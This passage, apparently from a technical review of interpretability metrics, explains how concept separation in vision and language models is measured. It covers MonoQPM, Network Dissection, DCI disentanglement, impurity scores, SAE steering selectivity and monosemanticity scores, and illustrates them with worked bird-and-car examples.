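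MonoQPM uses only photographs that the QPM classifies correctly, to avoid wrong labels and cases that the network never learned. It also ignores classes that don't use the feature, even though much of a QPM feature's activation can fall on them. If the feature also fires on a concept found only in those classes, MonoQPM can't discover that concept.

The third objection was that clustering needs dense representations. MonoQPM has a practical advantage here, since it needs only the finished QPM and its training photographs, not the ordinary network's decision layer. Its own decision layer is sparse and readable, but the evidence for its concepts is still dense, because its descriptions come from hundreds or thousands of inner channels, and no one knows what most of these detect.

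MonoQPM sets the number of concepts per feature automatically, but the number depends on the statistical criterion. On CUBCars, BIC gave 2.64 concepts per feature. Three other criteria gave between 2.03 and 3.74, but their APS fuzziness was almost the same (2.70 to 2.73, against 2.69 for BIC), so fuzziness can't show which number is right.

The number of concepts may also depend on the number of photographs. If the positions on the line don't follow a bell curve exactly, the benefit of adding a second curve grows in proportion to the number of photographs, while the penalty grows only with its logarithm. On ImageNet, the average feature serves 100 classes and has up to 128,000 photographs, so even a slight departure from a bell curve could justify another concept. Norrenbrock and colleagues found that MonoQPM generally identifies more concepts when each feature serves more classes, which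 they consider intuitive. But a feature that serves more classes also has more photographs, which could also explain the result.

Some of the concepts make little difference, and others bring back the problem of class-specific features. In one CUBCars feature, MonoQPM found three concepts but gave two of them to exactly the same classes, so the model behaves as if there were only two. In the aircraft dataset, some concepts belong to a single class, although the original feature was shared.

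Another problem, which also affects clustering, is that the rule for deciding which concept is present uses the logits, not the photograph. Suppose a photograph shows a cardinal, and its crest activates the crest-or-wheel feature, but the network gives the convertible 8 points and the cardinal 7. Because the convertible has the highest logit, the model labels the concept as a wheel and removes 3 points from the cardinal. The explanation then lists a wheel that isn't in the photograph, which makes the mistake look better supported than before. Since the model derived the concept from the class, a reader can't use it as evidence for that class.

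Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest that future versions could classify the inner activations to determine which concept is active. For example, a new photograph's position on the LDA line would show which curve it belongs to, regardless of which class the network predicts.

An independent test would need to determine whether each concept is present in this way, without using the logits, and compare the results with human labels for each photograph. It should include misclassified photographs and species not used in the LDA. It would also need to use the best temperature for every model and include random splits with the same group sizes, to show how far fuzziness falls when the groups are meaningless. As with the cowbird's red eye, the most informative photographs would be those in which the concept is hidden but the class is still recognizable, such as photographs of cardinals with their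 crests hidden.

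## Testing whether concepts have been separated

Norrenbrock and colleagues judged MonoQPM's splits mainly by fuzziness, which measures how good the predictions are. Other tests examine the features themselves by comparing them with labels, checking whether the inputs that activate a feature resemble each other, or changing a feature and measuring what else changes.

### Overlap with labelled regions

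Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested whether a filter responds to the same part of a photograph that a label marks. They merged several datasets into one, Broden, which marks 1,197 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. For each filter, they found the activation level that only 0.5 per cent of all map cells exceed. They then enlarged each map to the size of the photograph and marked the area above that level. The filter's score for a concept is the intersection over union:

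IoU = (area both marked and labelled) / (area marked, labelled or both),

with both areas added up over the photographs. A filter counts as a detector if its IoU exceeds 0.04, and a layer's score is the number of different concepts its filters detect.

For large concepts, the IoU threshold of 0.04 is less lenient than it looks. If a concept covers 10 per cent of the area and the filter marks 0.5 per cent, the IoU can't exceed 0.05, even if every marked cell lies inside the concept. For small concepts, a score this low means a poor match. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even in ResNet, only a small fraction of filters score above 0.04 for any concept.

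Bau and colleagues also asked people to check the labels. These raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the human-written labels for the interpretable filters in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. In the first layer, they accepted only 37 per cent of the automatic labels.

A polysemantic filter can pass the test. Suppose masks and folding roofs each cover 60 cells, and a filter marks 50 of the mask cells, 40 of the roof cells and nothing else. Its IoU is 50/100 = 0.50 for masks and 40/110 = 0.36 for roofs. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a filter may detect several concepts, but they keep only the highest-scoring label, so this filter would count as a mask detector. A filter that detects a concept missing from Broden would also score badly, even if its meaning were clear.

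The test showed that training had aligned some concepts with single features. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to 256 features of a scene classifier, and the number of detected concepts fell by 80 per cent. If concepts lay equally in all directions of feature space, that number would have stayed roughly the same. The task didn't require the alignment, because the rotated features contain the same information and a later layer can undo the rotation.

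*Net2Vec* (2018) measures the same kind of overlap for combinations of filters, which can reveal a concept that no single filter covers. Neither measurement shows whether the network uses a filter as a detector. Removing the filter, as Zhou and colleagues did with their bed filter, gives better evidence of that.

### Correlation, disentanglement and completeness

When labels apply to whole inputs, the simplest test is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For each concept, you find the feature whose values correlate most strongly with the label, then average these correlations over the concepts. The MCC is 1 if every concept has a feature that correlates perfectly with its label.

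A low MCC doesn't show what went wrong. Suppose half the birds in a dataset have crests, and that one feature fires on pointed crests and another on equally common round ones. Each feature's correlation with "crest" is only 0.58, although neither fires on anything else. A feature that mixes two concepts can also have a correlation of 0.58 with each of them.

In 2018, Eastwood and Williams proposed scores that distinguish these cases, and *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) extended them. A classifier learns to predict each concept from all the features. The importance R_ij measures how much feature i contributes to predicting concept j.

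Disentanglement measures whether a feature matters for only one concept. With a feature's importances scaled to sum to 1,

D_i = 1 + Σ_j R_ij log R_ij,

where the base of the logarithm is the number of concepts. A feature with importances of 0.9 for crest and 0.1 for red scores

1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 1 − 0.137 − 0.332 = 0.53.

A second concept with a tenth of the total importance therefore lowers the feature's score by almost half. Importances of 1 and 0 give a score of 1, and two importances of 0.5 give 0. If the test also included wheels and roofs, with importances of 0, the base of the logarithm would be 4 and the first feature would score 0.77. This makes scores from tests with different numbers of concepts hard to compare.

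Completeness measures whether a concept depends on only one feature. The formula is the same, but the sum runs over the features, the importances for each concept sum to 1, and the base is the number of features:

| Feature | Importance for crest | Importance for red | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| pointed crest | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| round crest | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| red head | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| red body | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
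| **Completeness** | **0.5** | **0.5** | |

Every feature here is perfectly selective, but no single feature shows whether a bird has a crest. Completeness can be low like this even when informativeness and explicitness are high. Informativeness measures whether a classifier can recover the concept from all the features together, and explicitness measures how simple that classifier can be.

### Purity when concepts are related

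When concepts are correlated, even a perfect crest feature helps predict redness. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore use the true labels as a baseline. They train a small network to predict concept j from the model's value for concept i and record its AUC as π_ij. They compute the same numbers from the labels, π*_ij, and combine the differences for k concepts into the oracle impurity score:

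OIS = (2/k) √( Σ_ij (π_ij − π*_ij)² ).

The score is 0 if the model's values predict all the concepts exactly as well as the labels do, and at most 1.

In the ten photographs where crests and red plumage usually occur together, the crest label predicts redness with an AUC of 0.8, and the red label predicts crests equally well. The original features have the same AUCs, so their impurity is 0. After whitening, each axis predicts both concepts perfectly, so the two AUCs rise to 1 and the impurity is √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28.

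Information about a concept can also be spread across several values that each predict it poorly. To detect this, the niche impurity score leaves out the values that correlate most with a concept, tests how well the remaining ones predict it, and averages the result over many cut-offs. A score of 0.5 means that the remaining values predict the concept no better than chance.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues checked both scores on two artificial representations of five moderately correlated concepts. In the pure version, they drew each value at random from 0.95 to 1 if the concept was present, and from 0 to 0.05 if it was absent. In the impure version, they divided each range into 16 bands and chose the band according to the other four concepts, so any one value determined all five concepts.

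| Score | Pure | Impure |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle impurity | 4.7% | 22.6% |
| Niche impurity | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| Disentanglement | 99.99% | 99.50% |

Disentanglement hardly changed, probably because each concept was still easy to predict from its own value, so the classifier had little reason to use the traces of it in other values. Oracle impurity detected the difference but understated it, because a purity test can find only the leakage that its predictor learns to use. By the metric's definition, a predictor that recovered everything would have given about 75 per cent.

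Impurity can also make a model less accurate when its concept values are corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained two concept bottleneck models on images of simple shapes, one with concept values between 0 and 1 and one with unrestricted values. The two models were similarly accurate, but the unrestricted one was less pure. When the researchers overwrote randomly chosen concept values to match the true labels, the purer model became more accurate. The other model's accuracy dropped significantly, because overwriting an impure value also disturbs the information it held about other concepts.

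### Four concepts in language models

The tests so far observe features without changing them. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, asked whether good scores on such tests predict that someone can control one concept without disturbing others. They generated sentences from a grammar with known values for four concepts:

- **Voice:** active or passive
- **Tense:** present or past
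- **Sentiment:** positive, neutral or negative
- **Domain:** news, science, fantasy or other

They created 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. They could also make two values occur together more often, such as positive sentiment and science, to see whether this made the concepts harder to separate.

They ran the sentences through two frozen language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations. These included ReLU SAEs, Top-K SAEs, SpADE (which makes weaker assumptions about how concepts lie in activation space), and sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs, which learn from the difference between two sentences' activations). They compared these with public SAEs trained on ordinary text, random SAEs, the original neurons, and linear probes, which are classifiers trained on the concept labels.

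Probes had the highest MCC, generally by a wide margin, until the training correlation reached about 0.9. Mueller and colleagues conclude that anyone who already knows which concepts to look for should use labels. SSAEs and Top-K SAEs did best among the methods that don't use labels. The public SAEs did about as well as the best SAEs trained on the generated sentences, although SSAEs did better than them on Pythia.

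The MCC of probes and SpADE stayed steady until the correlation between the two values in the training data reached 0.5, then declined. The MCC of SSAEs stayed steady even when the two values always occurred together.

Every type of SAE scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but low on completeness, which explains why the SAEs' MCC was far from ideal. Most latents responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents, as with the pointed and round crests. Probes generally kept improving until they used about ten latents.

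### Steering one concept at a time

For each concept value, such as "science", Mueller and colleagues then chose the latent that correlated with it most and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. They decoded the result, added back the SAE's original reconstruction error and ran the remaining layers of the language model. They used probes on the final layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept changed.

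Let E_ij be the size of the change in concept j when they steered the latent for concept i. The two main measures are

selectivity of latent i = E_ii / Σ_j E_ij,

independence of concept i = E_ii / Σ_j E_ji,

where j runs over the values of the other concepts. Selectivity is high if the latent has few side effects. Independence is high if latents for other concepts have little influence on this one. Both can exceed 1. The table gives the averages, with the training correlation in the second column.

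| SAE | Correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Steering raised the intended concept, but a latent with a selectivity of 0.29 changes the other concepts, in total, 3.4 times as much as its own. That total covers seven to nine other values, so the average side effect is around 40 per cent of the intended effect. Results varied between concepts, and the best latents were much more selective than average, with scores of up to 1.29.

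Given high disentanglement and low completeness, Mueller and colleagues had expected steering one latent to have too little effect on its own concept, not a large effect on unrelated ones.

They also steered two latents at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sum predicted the result almost perfectly, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00, so the latents didn't interact. But each latent still affected several concepts, so showing that two latents act separately doesn't show that either controls only one concept.

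### Why a selective latent can have side effects

Disentanglement depends on what activates a latent, whereas steering depends on what later layers do with the direction the latent adds. These can differ even when the SAE is perfect. Suppose a crest adds (1, 0.6) to two features and red plumage adds (0, 1). An SAE can recover both concepts exactly with the latents

crest = x₁ and red = x₂ − 0.6 x₁.

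Each latent follows one concept, so disentanglement and completeness are both 1. Suppose that later layers measure redness from x₂ alone. Raising the crest latent by 1 adds (1, 0.6) to the features, which raises the redness reading by 0.6. Raising the red latent by 1 raises the reading by 1, and raising both latents by 1 raises it by 1.6, the sum of their separate effects. This system has selective latents, side effects and no interaction, the same combination that Mueller and colleagues found.

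The side effect in this example comes from the network, not from a badly chosen latent. A real crest would raise the redness reading just as much, because the network has learned to associate crests with red plumage. Language models may likewise have learned that certain domains, tenses and tones go together. A side effect is therefore evidence against independent control, but it doesn't prove that the latent mixes concepts.

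Another possible reason is that the latents that detect a concept in the input are not the ones that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work that found almost no overlap between the two groups. The strength of the intervention may also matter, since five times the highest normal value is well outside the model's usual range. The sentences were also simple, with only four concepts, so the results show that the problem can occur but not how often it occurs in ordinary text.

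### The Monosemanticity Score

Most latents have no matching label. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, therefore measure whether the images that activate a latent look alike. A separate image encoder turns each image into a vector, and s_nm is the cosine similarity of images n and m. The latent's activations are rescaled to values ã between 0 and 1. The Monosemanticity Score (MS) is the weighted average similarity over all pairs:

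MS = Σ ã_n ã_m s_nm / Σ ã_n ã_m.

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) gives the formula as a weighted average, which divides by the total weight. Pach and colleagues print a version that divides by the number of pairs instead. A latent active on 1 per cent of images could then score at most about 0.0001, so their reported scores of up to 1.00 must come from the weighted average.

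Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 on each of two peacocks and 0.5 on a van. If the similarity is 0.8 between the peacocks and 0.1 between each peacock and the van, the score is (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.05) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.45. Without the van, the score would be 0.8.

Pach and colleagues compared the score with human judgement by showing people the 16 strongest images for each of two neurons or latents and asking which set's images looked more alike and focused on the same thing. Across 1,000 pairs, the majority agreed with the score 79 per cent of the time. Agreement was only 56 per cent when the scores differed by less than 0.1, but above 90 per cent when they differed greatly. These results support the score as a measure of visual similarity among strong examples. The comparison didn't test weaker activations or whether people could name the concept.

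The scores depend heavily on which encoder is used to measure similarity. CLIP's original neurons averaged 0.01 with DINOv2 and 0.48 with a smaller CLIP model. SAE latents scored higher than the neurons with both encoders, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any single score.

Even that comparison may overstate the benefit of SAEs. The original neurons all had almost the same score, with most differing by a few thousandths or less. Ordinary neurons are rarely inactive, so after rescaling, nearly every image has a substantial weight and the score approaches the average similarity between any two images. A neuron could respond most strongly to one clear concept and still get a low score because of its many moderate activations.

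Pach and colleagues also steered latents in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Raising a "pencil" latent turned a love poem into one about pencils. When they steered other latents on a blank image and asked for a one-word description, the average similarity between the answer and images associated with the latent rose from 0.212 to 0.259. These tests show that the latents influence the intended concept but, unlike Mueller and colleagues' test, don't measure how much other concepts changed.

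### The Tversky score

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, avoid the external encoder by describing each image by its set of active latents. A latent counts as active if it exceeds its average value in the training data. For two images with sets A and B, the similarity is the Tversky index:

TI = |A ∩ B| / (|A ∩ B| + α |A \ B| + β |B \ A|).

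The numerator counts the latents active in both images, and the other terms count those active in only one. With α = β = 1, which Filus and Pokuciński use, the index is the number of latents active in both images divided by the number active in either. A latent's Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS) is the average index over at most 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of images that activate it.

They trained 18 SAEs for each of three networks and compared TMS with MS on them. The middle column gives the average cosine similarity between images, using the same network embeddings as MS.

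| Network | Average similarity | Correlation of TMS with MS across latents |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.07 | 0.50 to 0.93 |
| BLIP2 | 0.33 | 0.62 to 0.82 |
| CLIP | 0.52 | 0.22 to 0.90 |

In CLIP, even unrelated images have embeddings that point in similar directions, which inflates MS. MS and TMS agreed most closely for DINOv3, where their correlation exceeded 0.75 in 16 of the 18 SAEs, but they still disagreed about some latents. One latent fired on islands and musical instruments, and another on animals, textures, boats and food. Both had an MS of about 0.3, with the second slightly higher, but the first had a TMS of 0.12 and the second 0.05. TMS better matches the impression that the second latent is more mixed.

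TMS instead depends on the SAE's other latents. It is based on the intuition that a latent for bird wings should often fire together with latents for beaks and feathers. This favours concepts that always appear in the same setting. Suppose one latent fires on red things, in equal numbers of cardinals and convertibles. Every cardinal also activates "crest" and "beak", and every convertible "wheel" and "roof". Two cardinals or two convertibles have an index of 1, but a cardinal and a convertible share only one latent out of five, for an index of 0.2. The red latent therefore scores about 0.6, while a latent that fires only on cardinals scores 1. MS is also biased towards class-specific latents, since two cardinals look more alike than a cardinal and a convertible.

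Filus and Pokuciński also tested whether the scores predict the effect of removing latents. They trained a linear classifier on each SAE's latents and zeroed the latent that mattered most for a class. With CLIP, the correlation across SAEs between the average score and the loss of accuracy was 0.78 for TMS and 0.72 for MS. The correlation was higher for MS than for TMS with DINOv3 (0.88 against 0.84) and BLIP2 (0.82 against 0.72). SAEs with fewer active latents tended to have both higher scores and larger losses, so sparsity may explain part of these correlations.

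Label-based measures can also rank networks differently from MS. Jacquier and colleagues measured class purity, the share of a latent's activation that falls on its most frequent class. In their standard Top-K SAEs for ImageNet with 32 active latents, a supervised vision transformer had the lowest average MS (0.35, against 0.50 for CLIP and 0.59 for SigLIP2) but the highest purity (0.42, against 0.29 and 0.36). They computed MS with each network's own embeddings, which may account for the reversal. Adding a sparsity penalty raised both measures in all three networks, so the measures agreed better within a network than between networks. Class purity also favours class detectors, so the red latent, which divides its activation evenly between two classes, would score 0.5.

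### One feature, four tests

The red feature from the four-class example shows what each kind of test can establish. It fires on every cardinal and convertible, and all the convertibles are red. The mask-or-roof feature fires on the same two classes after the convertibles are repainted in every colour. We assume that each class has the same number of photographs, and that similarity is 0.8 between photographs of the same class and 0.1 between photographs of different classes.

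| Test | Red | Mask or roof |
|---|---|---|
| Highest correlation with a matching label | 1 | 0.58 |
| Monosemanticity Score | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Cardinal's probability before and after a split by class | 53% → 61% | 53% → 61% |
| Response to a cardinal painted grey | off | on |

The label test gives the red feature a perfect score because the feature follows one property exactly. But MS gives it a middling score because cardinals and cars look different in every other respect, so MS can't distinguish the red feature from the mixed one.

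Better prediction doesn't show whether a split has separated a mixture of concepts or broken up a shared one. If one feature responds to both a cardinal's mask and a convertible's roof, a photograph of a cardinal adds a point to the convertible's score, and splitting the feature in two removes that point. Splitting a feature for red into "red bird" and "red car" removes the same kind of point and improves the prediction equally, even though red is a concept the two classes share. Lower fuzziness doesn't distinguish the two cases either.

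Painting the cardinal grey tests what the feature detects, while steering the feature tests how the network uses it. In this classifier, raising either feature by 1 adds one point to both the cardinal and convertible scores, so steering would not show which of the two features is mixed.

The label test works here only because the repainted cars separate redness from folding roofs. In the original dataset, where every convertible was red, the mask-or-roof feature would also have a correlation of 1 with "red". Labelled regions could still distinguish the feature from redness, since masks and roofs cover only part of the red area. With one label per photograph, the test works only if the dataset includes cardinals or convertibles of another colour.
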